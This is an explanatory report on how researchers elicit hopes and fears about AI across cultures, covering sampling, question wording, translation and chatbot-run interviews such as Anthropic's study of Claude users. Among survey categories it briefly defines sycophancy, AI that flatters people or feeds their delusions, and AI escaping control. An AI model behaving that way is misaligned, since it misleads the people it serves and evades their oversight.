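# Asking different cultures which AI futures they want and fear

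## What it means to ask people about AI futures

Companies, universities and civic groups now ask people in many countries what they hope and fear artificial intelligence (AI) will do. They use opinion polls, interviews, workshops and online discussions. Some want the answers to influence how developers build AI systems and how governments regulate them. The work borrows from survey research, cross-cultural psychology and futures studies, a field that uses scenarios and stories to think about possible futures.

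Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, draws on interviews conducted by a version of the company's chatbot, Claude. One interviewee, an entrepreneur in Nigeria living "hand to mouth" with no savings, hoped that smarter use of AI might offer a way out, but added that the outcome still depended on the person using it. Another, a software engineer in South Korea, worried that humanity has never had to deal with something smarter than itself and needs to think about how to prepare.

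A researcher can learn a fair amount about two people from these quotations, but almost nothing about their countries. The Nigerian, whose hope is about money, sees AI as a tool whose effect depends on its user. The Korean fears for the whole species. We can't conclude from this that Nigerians are more hopeful than Koreans, because Anthropic chose which quotations to print. Elsewhere it quotes another South Korean, who happily describes a video-editing program for people with hearing disabilities that took three weeks to build with AI. The contrast may also come from occupation or income, since a software engineer and an entrepreneur without savings would probably give different answers even if they lived in the same country. The Nigerian doesn't mention superhuman machines, which could mean either that the idea isn't frightening or that it never came up.

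### Mentioning a danger and rejecting it

*Elicitation* means drawing out people's views through a planned procedure, such as an interview, a rating task or a workshop. A *vision* is a person's or group's description of a future they want (a hope) or want to avoid (a fear). *Salience* is how readily a hope or fear comes to mind unprompted, which researchers measure by counting how many people mention it. *Aversion* is how strongly people reject an outcome when asked about it, whether or not they would have mentioned it themselves.

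How often people think about or mention a possible future is a poor measure of how much they fear it. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, nearly all of them on Americans, going back to 1945. The typical adult seldom thought or worried about nuclear war, but reported fear, terror and worry when asked directly what emotions it brought to mind. Support for a mutual freeze on nuclear arms was 77 per cent, with few differences by gender, age, income or education. Counting mentions alone would therefore make nuclear war look like a minor concern.

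Something close to an experiment took place in November 1983, when *The Day After*, a television drama about the aftermath of a nuclear attack, was broadcast to tens of millions of Americans and researchers ran dozens of studies around it. People thought about nuclear war more often afterwards, even if they had not watched, but the effect faded within weeks. Their policy preferences did not measurably change. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Fiske points out, support for a nuclear freeze was already so high that it had little room to rise. Still, the results suggest that how often people think about nuclear war is distinct from which policies they prefer.

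The same split appears less clearly in later American work. FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016) reported that nuclear weapons ranked exceptionally low among the public's concerns. When Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) gave people a list of dangers, 53.7 per cent said they were afraid or very afraid of Russia using nuclear weapons. The findings are nine years apart, with a war in Ukraine in between, so the change of method cannot explain the whole difference.

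People's aversion to an outcome can also depend on how it is described, which a single percentage doesn't show. *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan, 2025) reports that survey experiments find public support for using nuclear weapons to be high and easily shifted. Logan suggests this is because the issue has low salience and people know little about it. This finding is consistent with the 77 per cent, because a person can dread nuclear war and still approve of a nuclear strike when a questionnaire describes one that seems to serve a purpose.

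In Anthropic's interviews, 6.7 per cent of respondents raised what the company classed as existential risk, meaning AI that escapes control, has aims at odds with humanity's or threatens extinction. This figure measures how salient the risk was to respondents. It gives no reason to think that the other 93 per cent would accept extinction, and it doesn't show that they would reject every development a worried researcher would class as an existential risk.

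### Three questions that run together

"What future do you want with AI?" can mean at least three things:

1. **Personal:** what do people want AI to do in their own lives?
2. **Societal:** what kind of society do they want AI to help bring about?
3. **Long-run:** what future do they want for humanity?

People's wishes for themselves do not add up to a vision for society. A translator may want AI to finish her drafts by noon, but also want a society in which translators can earn a living, and hope that people will still speak thousands of languages in five hundred years. She can coherently want all three, but if every translator and client had AI that could do this, translators might no longer be able to earn a living. Similarly, if ten rival shopkeepers each hope that AI will put them ahead of the other nine, an interviewer will record ten similar hopes, at most one of which can come true.

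Small differences in wording change which question people answer. Anthropic asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Most answers concerned work, time, money and self-improvement, and only 9.4 per cent of respondents had a change in society as their main hope, which is unsurprising given the words "for you". At the workshop in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), organisers instead asked participants to picture the world they wanted to live in ten years from now, say what values would define it and what part AI might play, and then reason backwards to the steps that could lead there, a technique called backcasting. Participants described shared prosperity, decentralised power over AI and trusted public institutions. They were also a different group of people from Anthropic's respondents, who were Claude users, so wording and recruitment each explain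 some of the contrast.

Most existing exercises ask about the personal or the societal level. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), for example, finds that people's concerns centre on lost jobs, violated privacy and loss of control. In one international survey it covers, 53 per cent of respondents expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. Few exercises ask the long-run question directly. It tends to come up when a respondent raises it, as the South Korean engineer did.

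Most of the data on which AI futures people want and fear come from questions about the nearer future. This makes it harder to tell whether humanity agrees on which disasters to avoid, because those disasters include long-run ones such as *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects for a good future.

### Why anyone asks, and why one country is not enough

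One reason to ask people about AI futures is to guide developers. The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs recurring online discussions called *Global Dialogues* with participants around the world, objects that a small fraction of the people whom AI will affect decide how and when to release models and what principles should govern their behaviour. The organisers expect this to lead to blind spots and missed points of failure. They want the results to steer model development and policy, and to make common priorities obvious so that advocates can point to them. For the group's earlier assemblies, in 2023 and 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI safety institute committed to taking the public's views into account. Anthropic also says that its own interviews inform how it builds Claude, though public consultation is hard to tell apart from market research when a company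 interviews its own users.

Academic researchers have a wider set of motives. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 computing papers that used scenarios to explore the future of a technology. Some collected the needs and values of the people a technology would affect, or tested reactions to a product before its launch. Others tried to anticipate threats, provoke ethical reflection, or give marginalised groups a chance to imagine technologies of their own. The review's caution that scenarios are never neutral, because someone chose which futures to describe, applies to the whole field.

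A government considering an agreement to restrain some dangerous use of AI also has reason to care whether the other country's public fears the same outcome. In the surveys that Fiske reviewed, the typical American supported a mutual nuclear freeze but not a unilateral one. Their support depended on what the Soviet Union would do, and polling only Americans could not show whether Soviet citizens felt the same way.

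Even a company with no interest in treaties can mistake a local preference for a universal one if it surveys only one country. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked European American, African American and Chinese respondents about their ideal AI. European Americans put more weight on controlling it, and preferred AI with little autonomy or spontaneity and no emotion. Chinese respondents cared less about control and more about connecting with it. A team that had surveyed only European Americans might well have reported that people in general want to control AI.

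Ge and colleagues explain the difference by how people see themselves. In their account, people who mostly see themselves as independent individuals treat their environment, including AI, as an inert background for their actions. An AI that influences people is less intrusive to those who see themselves as bound up with others and their surroundings. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and the results don't divide neatly between East and West, since African Americans' answers resembled those of both other groups, so both patterns appeared within one country.

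### Culture, and countries as a stand-in for it

By 1952 two anthropologists had collected 164 definitions of culture. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) identifies what most definitions have in common, and this report follows it in using *culture* to mean the fairly stable values, beliefs, norms, traditions and products that a population shares. The population need not be a nation. Ge and colleagues stress that profession, class, age, gender and ethnicity can all define cultural groups, and that cultures change.

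Researchers still compare countries because nationality is easier to record than culture. A country is a good proxy for a culture only if its residents hold similar values that differ from those held elsewhere. Taras and colleagues tested this on 558 studies of cultural values and found that about 80 per cent of the variation lay *within* countries. If the remaining fifth lies between countries, the typical gap in values between two people from different countries is about 12 per cent larger than the gap between two people from the same country ($\sqrt{1/0.8} \approx 1.12$).

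Those studies all used the same framework, built around work-related values, and attitudes to AI could follow national lines more closely than those values do, or less closely. But the reasons for doubt apply beyond those studies. Nigeria, where the hopeful entrepreneur lives, took its modern form in 1914, when the British merged two colonies for administrative convenience, so "what Nigerians want from AI" is an average over many peoples.

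National averages are still useful. People in the same country often share schools, media and economic conditions, which makes their views more alike. National governments also make laws and sign treaties, so researchers should compare countries to learn what a government could sign and defend at home, but comparing faiths or occupations might work better for studying how moral traditions shape hopes.

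### Sixty years of asking

Cross-national studies of hopes and fears are older than most AI technology. Around 1960, interviewers for the American psychologist Hadley Cantril questioned 18,653 adults face to face in 14 countries. As the World Database of Happiness' *Study Cantril (1965)* describes, they asked an open question about people's worries for their country's future and sorted the replies into categories. The results therefore measure which worries were most on people's minds. A later study led by the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung asked people aged 15 to 40 in eleven countries about war, disarmament and whether the year 2000 felt near or distant. From the late 2010s, the Global AI Narratives initiative held workshops with local experts on how different societies perceive and imagine intelligent machines.

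Barnett and colleagues counted an average of two scenario papers a year in computing between 2015 and 2020, and 15 in 2024. Of the 21 papers that dealt mainly with AI, all but one appeared in 2022 or later. In December 2025, Anthropic used its AI model Claude to interview 80,508 of its users in 70 languages within a week, more than four times Cantril's total.

All these answers are now evidence in a debate about consensus. Some argue that people who cannot agree on a good future can still agree, each for their own moral reasons, on which catastrophes to avoid. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an *overlapping consensus*. Others argue that such agreement has little substance, because what people count as a catastrophe, and what they think is worth giving up to prevent one, depends on the visions of a good future they disagree about.

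## Choosing whom to ask and how to word the questions

A team comparing hopes and fears about AI across cultures has to choose its respondents before writing the questions, because that choice limits what it can claim about people it didn't ask.

### Whom to ask

A product's users are the easiest people to reach, and they can say what AI has already done for them, which people who have never tried it can't. Anthropic got its 80,508 interviews by inviting everyone with a Claude account. This was a *convenience sample*, meaning participants chosen because they are easy to reach, not because they represent a population. A random sample of that size from all the world's adults would have had a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point. But inviting more users doesn't bring in non-users, and Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that only 17.8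 per cent of the world's working-age population used AI in early 2026. About 23,000 of Anthropic's respondents lived in North America and about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 15 per cent of the world's people.

Surveying only AI users does the most damage to comparisons between countries. Microsoft estimates that 70.1 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, against 31.3 per cent in the United States. The averages were 27.5 per cent for developed countries and 15.4 per cent for developing ones, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). AI users are therefore most of the working-age population in one country and a small, probably keen minority in another. Anthropic found that its interviewees in Africa, South America and much of Asia were more positive about AI than those in Europe or the United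 States, but it acknowledges that its users are probably skewed towards early adopters. The regional difference may be real, but a users-only sample could produce it even if the general public felt the same way in every region.

A commercial online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys for a reward. Panels are fast. Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google in under three weeks. Researchers can also set quotas so that a sample matches the population on chosen traits. For *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues recruited 500 people from one company's panel in each country and matched them on age and gender. A sample matched this way can still be unrepresentative on other traits. For example, it can include the right number of Indian women over fifty but hardly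 any who live in a village.

The choice of panel can change the answers too. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares 1,099 American adults recruited through Ipsos with 1,510 recruited through Prolific, a website popular with academics, in late 2024. The two groups differed significantly on some questions even after weighting to the American census. Culture can't explain this, since both groups were American, so a team that uses different panels in different countries may mistake differences between the panels for cultural differences. Ipsos (2025), for example, used a panel whose members it recruits at random in the United States, but in countries such as Britain, India and Nigeria it used its own and partners' panels plus "river sampling", which recruits people as they browse the web.

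In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. This is the best basis for saying what people in a country think, but it takes a lot of work. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes how the polling company Gallup interviewed 143,459 people in 140 countries and territories about dangers in their lives. For face-to-face interviews, Gallup selects 100 to 125 small areas per country. The interviewer starts at a set address, always moves to the right and tries every third household. A computer then picks which resident aged 15 or over will answer.

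Random selection helps less when most people refuse. Pew Research Center got answers from 89 per cent of the American panel members it approached in March 2025, but the response rate was 3 per cent once it counted everyone who had declined to join the panel or had left it. Survey methods can also differ between countries. In China, Gallup used a web survey of volunteers from commercial panels, so its Chinese figures are weaker evidence than its Nigerian ones. For the *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), commissioned by the United Nations Development Programme, interviewers telephoned most people, but respondents in Germany and the United States answered online. A gap between Germans and people in the telephone countries could come from this difference in method, since some people won't tell a stranger what they would type into a form.

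Surveys record what people think when asked. A *mini-public* is a small, varied group of ordinary residents who learn about and discuss a public question. Organisers typically invite people at random, then draw lots among those who accept so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, education and region. The method suits unfamiliar subjects, which include most long-run futures with AI. It measures national opinion poorly, because a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points at best, and members who have heard days of expert evidence no longer resemble the public. A random draw can also miss small communities. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population has a 37 per cent chance of having no member among 100 people drawn at random ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). Organisers can ask incoming members and a random sample of the public the same few questions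 about AI, and should worry if the members hold much stronger views.

A team can also define its groups by language, faith or indigenous membership. One reason to do so is that most variation in cultural values lies within countries. Another is that national samples cover such communities poorly. A sample of 1,000 contains about 20 members of a people who make up 2 per cent of the population, and Gallup may leave out places that interviewers can reach only by foot, animal or small boat, where some indigenous peoples live. However, there is rarely a list of members to draw from. Teams that recruit through a church or a tribal council tend to get people close to its leaders. If respondents keep repeating the institution's official position, the sample probably represents the institution's views rather than the community's.

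Groups of this kind also need a fair comparison. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* covers the eighth round of the Global Dialogues, which included a claim that a guaranteed income would breed laziness and corruption. Ten per cent of Buddhist participants agreed, against 75 per cent of participants in Indonesia. This suggests that faith matters, but the comparison is between a religion and a country, and the organisers picked it as one of the sharpest divides they could find.

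### How many people a comparison needs

For a random sample of $n$ people, of whom a share $p$ give a particular answer, the 95 per cent margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. It is widest when $p$ is one half. The eighth Global Dialogue had 1,041 participants in 64 countries, an average of 16 per country. Dong and colleagues had 500 participants.

| People per country | Margin on a 50% answer | Margin on a gap between two countries |
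|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 points | 34 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 500 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 4 points |

With 16 people from each country, a researcher who finds that half of the Kenyans and three quarters of the Koreans share a fear can't tell whether the two countries differ. The Collective Intelligence Project accepts this and says it aimed for an overview of regional patterns rather than precise results for each country.

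Such a design can still show whether a preference appears in most places. Asked to choose between two societies in which AI handles most tasks, 52 per cent of participants preferred the one that guaranteed jobs and 39 per cent the one that guaranteed an income. The jobs option led clearly in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America, and narrowly in North America. One unusual country is unlikely to have produced a lead on several continents, even though no single country's figure is usable.

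The pooled figure is less reliable than a sample of 1,041 people suggests, because the participants don't resemble the world's population. All came from Prolific, most lived in cities, and two thirds were under 35. Researchers can correct for this by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups, but this reduces precision. If group $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the population and $p_i$ of the sample, weighting divides the effective sample size by $\sum q_i^2/p_i$, which statisticians call the design effect. For example, if half the population is rural but only a tenth of the sample is, the design effect is $0.25/0.1 + 0.25/0.9 \approx 2.8$, so 1,000 respondents give about as much precision as a representative sample of 360. Nearly all of the loss comes from the rural side, where 100 people represent half the population.

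Hadfield (2026) did this calculation in *The Global Representativeness Index* for the first seven Global Dialogues, which his own organisation runs. Once weighted to match the world's population by country, gender and age, an average round of 1,075 people was as precise as a random sample of 189. If the eighth round was about as precise, the margin of error on the 13-point lead for jobs is also about 13 points. Even that margin understates the uncertainty, because weighting assumes that rural people who joined Prolific think like those who didn't.

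Hadfield's comparison with the World Values Survey, a long-running academic study, shows the trade-off between covering more countries and surveying more people. That survey covers fewer countries per round, about 40 against 59, and so matches the world's population less closely, but its rounds average 57,600 people, with an effective sample size of 5,695. For comparing cultures, the number of people surveyed in each country matters more than the number of countries. With the same 1,041 people, the Collective Intelligence Project could have surveyed about 520 in each of two countries and detected a gap of 6 percentage points between them if the samples were random.

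### What the question covers

Open questions measure salience and closed ones can measure aversion, but both formats have practical problems. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Talking Risk* (2019) details the long interviews in which Gallup tested questions before the first World Risk Poll. When interviewers read out a list of dangers, many people forgot some of the options, and homemakers could not find cooking, which they saw as their main risk. Some people could not think of three risks when asked an open question. Gallup kept open questions out of the final survey mostly because it could not record, translate and sort 145,000 replies in some 140 languages. Anthropic has since used its own AI model for much of that kind of work.

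A question that makes people choose between hope and fear about AI will mislead, whatever its format. In late 2025, Gallup tested AI questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, report that many participants resisted being asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried. One Indian woman said she was 70 per cent hopeful and 30 per cent worried. Larger surveys also find mixed feelings. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 to 59 per cent between 2024 and 2025, while the share who feel nervous about them also rose, to 52 per cent. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* finds that the same people often feel both. Gallup's final questionnaire asks about each feeling separately.

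The question must also make clear whose future it is about. A British participant in Gallup's tests said "I am not so worried for myself" but did worry about jobs for people early in their careers. Her answer to "What do you fear from AI?" would have depended on whether she took it to be about herself or about others. Asking what most people in the country fear doesn't help. When Dong and colleagues tried this, respondents mostly reported their own level of fear and adjusted it upwards, so most overestimated the national average. A cash-like reward for accuracy made no significant difference. To learn what people want for their society, a team should ask them directly.

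The time horizon in a question can also change the answer. An Indian participant told Gallup that AI might become better in the future but for now could ruin lives, so this person would have given opposite answers about "now" and "in twenty years". Asking about the distant future leads people to consider their children and grandchildren, but some people object to forecasting. In the tests for the World Risk Poll, religious respondents were reluctant to guess whether they would come to harm in the next year, and others felt that predicting their finances would tempt fate. A researcher could easily misread their silence as a lack of fear. Asking what people want instead of what they expect probably helps, since someone can pray for an outcome without predicting it.

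People's answers also depend on the AI they picture, which for most of Gallup's participants was a chatbot. Someone picturing a chatbot will worry about wrong answers, while someone picturing a machine that outperforms every scientist will worry about other things. If people in different countries typically picture different AIs, their fears will differ even if they would react identically to the same machine. Dong and colleagues asked participants to rate AI "at its full potential", and ideas of that potential differed between countries far more than chance would explain. They wanted to measure those beliefs, and found that a country's fear of AI in a job tracked the gap between the traits people thought the job required and the traits they thought AI could have. A team that wants everyone to react to the same AI has to describe what it can do. The Collective Intelligence Project's phrase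 "AI handles most tasks" comes closer to doing this. If respondents still talk about chatbots that invent facts, they haven't taken in the description.

### Asking about hopes first

Anthropic's interviewer asked people what they wanted from AI, and then what might counter that vision. Most of the hopes were personal, so the follow-up question led people toward personal fears too. A father who has just said he wants more time with his children will think of things that could take that time away. He may also fear a war fought with autonomous weapons, but the question doesn't prompt him to mention it.

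This matters for the claim that people share fears more widely than hopes. If interviewers ask people for the reverse of their own hopes, the fears will come out about as varied as the hopes, whatever people would have said if asked about fears alone. Anthropic concedes that the question order may have led people to dwell on tensions between hope and fear. It replies that an order effect should be about equally strong for every topic, whereas the link between hopes and matching fears was almost twice as strong for some topics as for others. That is good evidence that order isn't the whole explanation, but the effect could still be large, because a leading question can influence answers more on some topics than on others.

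If the sections of a questionnaire stay in a fixed order, earlier ones can affect answers to later ones, even when the items within each section are shuffled. Dong and colleagues randomised the occupations and traits, but everyone first rated which traits a job needs, then whether AI could have them, and then how afraid they were. Someone who has just decided that a machine can't be warm may be more afraid of one that looks after the elderly.

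A symmetrical design uses two questions that differ only in whether the outcome is wanted or unwanted. Both cover the same people, period and level of AI, and allow the same number of answers. A computer randomly chooses which question each person hears first. The researchers then compare the hopes of those who heard the hope question first with the fears of those who heard the fear question first, because the other question can't have influenced either group's answers. The difference between fears named first and fears named second shows the size of the order effect, which the researchers can compare across countries.

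### Taking the questions into other languages

The standard safeguard is back-translation. One translator translates the questionnaire into the new language, another who hasn't seen the original translates it back into English, and the team compares the two English versions. Dong and colleagues did this for their questions and for the subtitles of a short video explaining AI. Gallup instead asks an independent reviewer who knows survey methods to revise each translation, and it forbids interviewers to depart from the script.

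Back-translation catches mistakes, but a word can translate back correctly and still mean something different to the people who hear it. The German *Sicherheit* covers both safety and security, so a question about "AI safety" may make people think of burglars and hackers. "Autonomy" is ambiguous even in English, where it can mean a person's freedom to run her own life, which people usually hope for, or a machine's ability to act without supervision, which they often fear. In Spain, *autonomía* also suggests regional self-government. Writing "people decide for themselves" or "the machine acts without asking anyone" is safer than using the noun.

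Gallup found one such case in the word "risk". In 90 test interviews across eight countries, ten for each language version, it asked people what the word meant to them. In some languages it had more than one meaning. Most people spoke of danger, but a sizeable number spoke of money and saw a risk as a bet that could ruin them or make them rich. Someone who thinks of a bet may welcome a risk that others dread, so Gallup had interviewers read everyone a definition that mentioned both harm and possible reward. "Safety" needed no definition, because people in all eight countries thought of similar things, such as home, family and seat belts. These everyday associations differ greatly from what AI researchers mean by the word.

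What respondents understand by "AI" has changed over time. In the pilot for the same poll, in December 2018, some less-educated respondents found the concept hard to understand. By late 2025, Gallup's participants had a clear but narrow idea of AI, and an abstract definition about computers doing what usually takes human thinking confused them. Gallup settled on a description that lists common uses and names tools familiar in each country. This makes the question easier to understand but somewhat less comparable across countries, because people hear different examples. Gallup plans to check whether the answers remain comparable.

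Translation can't fix a question built on an idea that belongs to one culture. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) finds that public surveys on AI are vulnerable to Western assumptions in how they present ethical concepts and social values. Researchers from each country should therefore help to draft the questions, not just translate them. They can also spot questions that would offend people. In Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, for example, some people found it insulting to be asked how important religion was to them.

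### A design for five countries

Suppose a team wants to find out whether people in Brazil, Germany, India, Nigeria and South Korea share their fears about AI more widely than their hopes. It draws a national probability sample of 1,000 adults in each country, 5,000 in all. Interviewers ask the questions everywhere, in person in Brazil, India and Nigeria and by telephone in Germany and South Korea. They begin by reading out the assumed level of AI:

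> Computer programs such as ChatGPT can write, make pictures and answer questions. Imagine that twenty years from now, these programs and the machines they control can do almost any work as well as a skilled person.

The text leaves out who owns the machines, who benefits and whether they obey, because respondents may want to raise those points themselves. Interviewers read it to everyone, including people who have never heard of AI. Gallup skips its attitude questions for that group, which is reasonable when the subject is today's products, but here it would remove more people in some countries than in others. The two questions follow, in random order:

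1. In that future, what one thing would you most want to happen to people in [country] because of AI?
2. In that future, what one thing would you most want *not* to happen to people in [country] because of AI?

About 500 people in each country hear each question first. If clustering and weighting halve the effective sample, which is a cautious guess, each group of 500 is as precise as a simple random sample of 250. The margin of error is then about 6 points for one country and 9 for the gap between two countries. If 30 per cent of Brazilians and 35 per cent of Germans name mass unemployment, the team should report no difference. Five countries make ten pairs, and about one comparison in twenty will look significant by chance, so the team should write down beforehand which gaps it will test.

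The team tests the questions in ten interviews per language, as in the World Risk Poll, which makes 120 interviews if it uses Portuguese, German, Korean, four languages in Nigeria and five in India. These interviews should mainly check that people hear the "not" in the second question, which is easy to miss over the telephone. After both open questions, interviewers read out six outcomes, three attractive and three terrible, and people rate each from 0 to 10. The ratings measure aversion to disasters that few people mention without prompting, and they come last so that the list can't suggest answers to the open questions.

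China is the most obvious country missing, especially for anyone interested in treaties. If the team can only reach volunteers from a web panel there, it should also survey the same kind of panel in one of the other five countries, to see how much this way of recruiting people affects the answers.

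## Open interviews and online dialogues with thousands of people

Language models can now translate and sort thousands of open answers cheaply, which Gallup couldn't do for the World Risk Poll. They can also ask each person a follow-up question, which a printed form can't. Two organisations have used them to ask people around the world about AI. Anthropic had its chatbot Claude interview people one at a time, while the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asks about a thousand people the same questions in each round of its Global Dialogues.

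### How an AI interview works

For AI interviews at Anthropic, researchers set the goals, Claude drafts questions and a plan for the conversation, and the researchers edit both. Standing instructions tell Claude how to behave as an interviewer. When Anthropic (2025) tried this method with 1,250 professionals, those instructions included the researchers' hypotheses about each group. This is risky because an interviewer who knows what the researchers expect to find may look harder for it.

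The participant then opens a chat window and types for 10 to 15 minutes. Everyone gets the same main questions, and in between the model writes follow-ups that depend on what the person has just said. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, describe a system simple enough to show what happens between one question and the next. It uses a small language model in three roles:

1. A classifier checks whether the person has already answered the next main question, in which case the system skips it.
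2. A second component rewords the next question, where necessary, to fit the earlier answers.
3. A third writes the follow-ups.

The researchers wrote every main question themselves so that they could justify each one. Some earlier systems let the model invent questions under broad headings.

After the interviews, Claude reads and sorts the transcripts. In Anthropic's main study, it chose one category for each person's hope but marked every concern the person raised. It also picked out quotations that seemed representative. Anthropic's researchers analysed the answers after removing names, and checked by hand that the quotations they printed didn't identify anyone. Anthropic says its researchers also work with the tool throughout to validate the findings, but they can hardly have read every transcript, since 80,508 interviews at five minutes each would take one person more than three years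 of full-time work.

The follow-ups can change which category a person ends up in. Many respondents first said they wanted to get through their work faster, then mentioned other wishes when Claude asked what this would make possible for them. One Colombian office worker talked about being more efficient, and then about cooking with their mother on a Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. That answer could be counted as a hope about work or about free time, depending on which half is used. Anthropic concludes that most of the hopes are ultimately about living better, not working faster. It may be right, but asking people why they want to save time encourages them to give a nobler motive than the one they started with, since few will reply that they'd like to do more work.

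### Whether people say as much to a machine

Guven and colleagues ran what they describe as the first direct comparison of AI and human interviewers. They randomly assigned 41 university students to be interviewed by an AI or a human. Both groups used the same text chat and the same interview guide, which covered times when students had needed help with their studies. Interviews took about as long in both groups, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and collected roughly 65 per cent more text. Students wrote somewhat more per question to a human interviewer, but that difference could be due to chance. Only students talking to the AI skipped questions.

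Two coders then rated how specific the answers were, from 1 to 5, and found no difference between the groups. But the experiment had too few students to rule out a gap of up to three quarters of a point, which would be large on this scale. It also provides no evidence about cultural differences, since all the interviews were in English at one university.

On the first day, the AI interviewer repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long, irrelevant passages. The team threw out all four of that day's AI interviews and fixed the system. Claude is a far stronger model than the small one these researchers used, so faults this crude are less likely in Anthropic's study. But a fault is harder to spot among 80,000 interviews than among four, especially if it affects only one language out of 70.

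Other critics doubt that a machine can do this kind of research. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, argue that interviewing depends on the interviewer's own life experience. Someone who grew up poor may talk about debt more freely with an interviewer who also did. A human interviewer can also reflect on how her background affects the conversation and tell readers about it, which Claude can't do because it has no such background. Thorpe, in *We need to build a qualitative renaissance*, reports a similar controversy among market researchers over Anthropic's use of the word "qualitative".

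On some subjects, though, people may well tell a machine more than they would tell another person, because shame keeps them quiet in front of other people. Several of Anthropic's respondents valued AI because it didn't judge them, and one American student had told Claude things they couldn't tell their partner.

For comparing cultures, though, how frank people are on average matters less than whether they are equally frank everywhere. If Japanese users open up to a chatbot and Nigerian users are polite to it, the two countries will appear to differ in their fears even if they don't. Cotter and colleagues also point out that Anthropic didn't say how Claude was instructed to write follow-up questions. For a study that counts hopes and fears, this is a more serious problem than Claude's lack of a biography, because the follow-up questions partly determine which hopes and fears people mention.

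### What Claude's users hope for and worry about

For the main study, in December 2025, Anthropic invited people whose personal Claude accounts were at least two weeks old, and users in 159 countries took part. Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever. The largest earlier ones it found were a USC Shoah Foundation archive of video testimony and a World Bank project on poverty, each with about 60,000 participants. The total of 80,508 participants excludes people who never answered the question about concerns, and those who gave up early may have differed from those who stayed.

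Claude asked people what they had last used a chatbot for, followed by the "magic wand" question about what AI would do for them. It also asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and 81 per cent described a way it had. Claude then asked whether AI's development could go against that vision "or what you value". The last four words are useful because someone who wished for a tidier inbox could still bring up autonomous weapons.

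| Main hope (one per person) | Share | Concerns (any number) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Unreliability | 26.7% |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Life management | 13.5% | Human autonomy and agency | 21.9% |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Governance | 14.7% |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Misinformation | 13.6% |
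| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | Malicious use | 13.0% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Meaning and creativity | 11.7% |
| | | Overrestriction | 11.7% |
| | | Wellbeing and dependency | 11.2% |
| | | Sycophancy | 10.8% |
| | | Existential risk | 6.7% |

The label "professional excellence" means handing routine tasks to AI in order to do better work. "Personal transformation" covers self-understanding, mental health and companionship, and 5 per cent of the people in that category wanted a romantic relationship with an AI. "Cognitive atrophy" is losing the ability to think for oneself, and "sycophancy" is AI that flatters people or feeds their delusions. People who hoped for social change talked mostly about medicine, often because someone in the family was ill. One Polish engineer hoped for a cure for their daughter's neural disorder.

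The table's figures for hopes and concerns aren't directly comparable. Each person was coded with one hope but an average of 2.3 concerns, so more people can share any given concern. Unreliability was a concern for 26.7 per cent of people but makes up only about 12 per cent of all the concerns voiced ($26.7/230$), while professional excellence makes up 18.8 per cent of the hopes. The gap between 26.7 and 18.8 reflects the coding rules and doesn't show that fears are more widely shared than hopes.

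"Overrestriction" is the fear that AI will be too cautious and limited by safety measures. Nearly twice as many people raised it as raised existential risk. People who want fewer limits on AI and people who want stricter laws both count as worried, but a rule that reassures one group may alarm the other. Some large disasters are also counted under labels other than existential risk. Bioweapons and autonomous weapons come under malicious use, along with ordinary scams, and authoritarian control comes under surveillance. The 6.7 per cent figure for existential risk therefore leaves out some people who had a catastrophe in mind.

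How salient a topic appears in the same interviews also depends on whether Claude counted only answers to a particular question or mentions anywhere in the interview. In a second analysis, it searched each whole interview for certain benefits and harms. Learning was the main hope of 8.4 per cent of people, but 33 per cent mentioned it somewhere as a benefit. The figure for unreliability rose from 26.7 to 37 per cent.

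The gap is much wider when people choose from a list. In November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. Sixty-four per cent feared that AI would cause job losses, and 56 per cent feared becoming mentally dependent on it. In the interviews, only 24.6 per cent of Claude users in North America brought up jobs and the economy unprompted. Forty-eight per cent of the Americans surveyed put curing diseases among their top three hopes, whereas all the hopes for society in the interviews combined came to 9.4 per cent.

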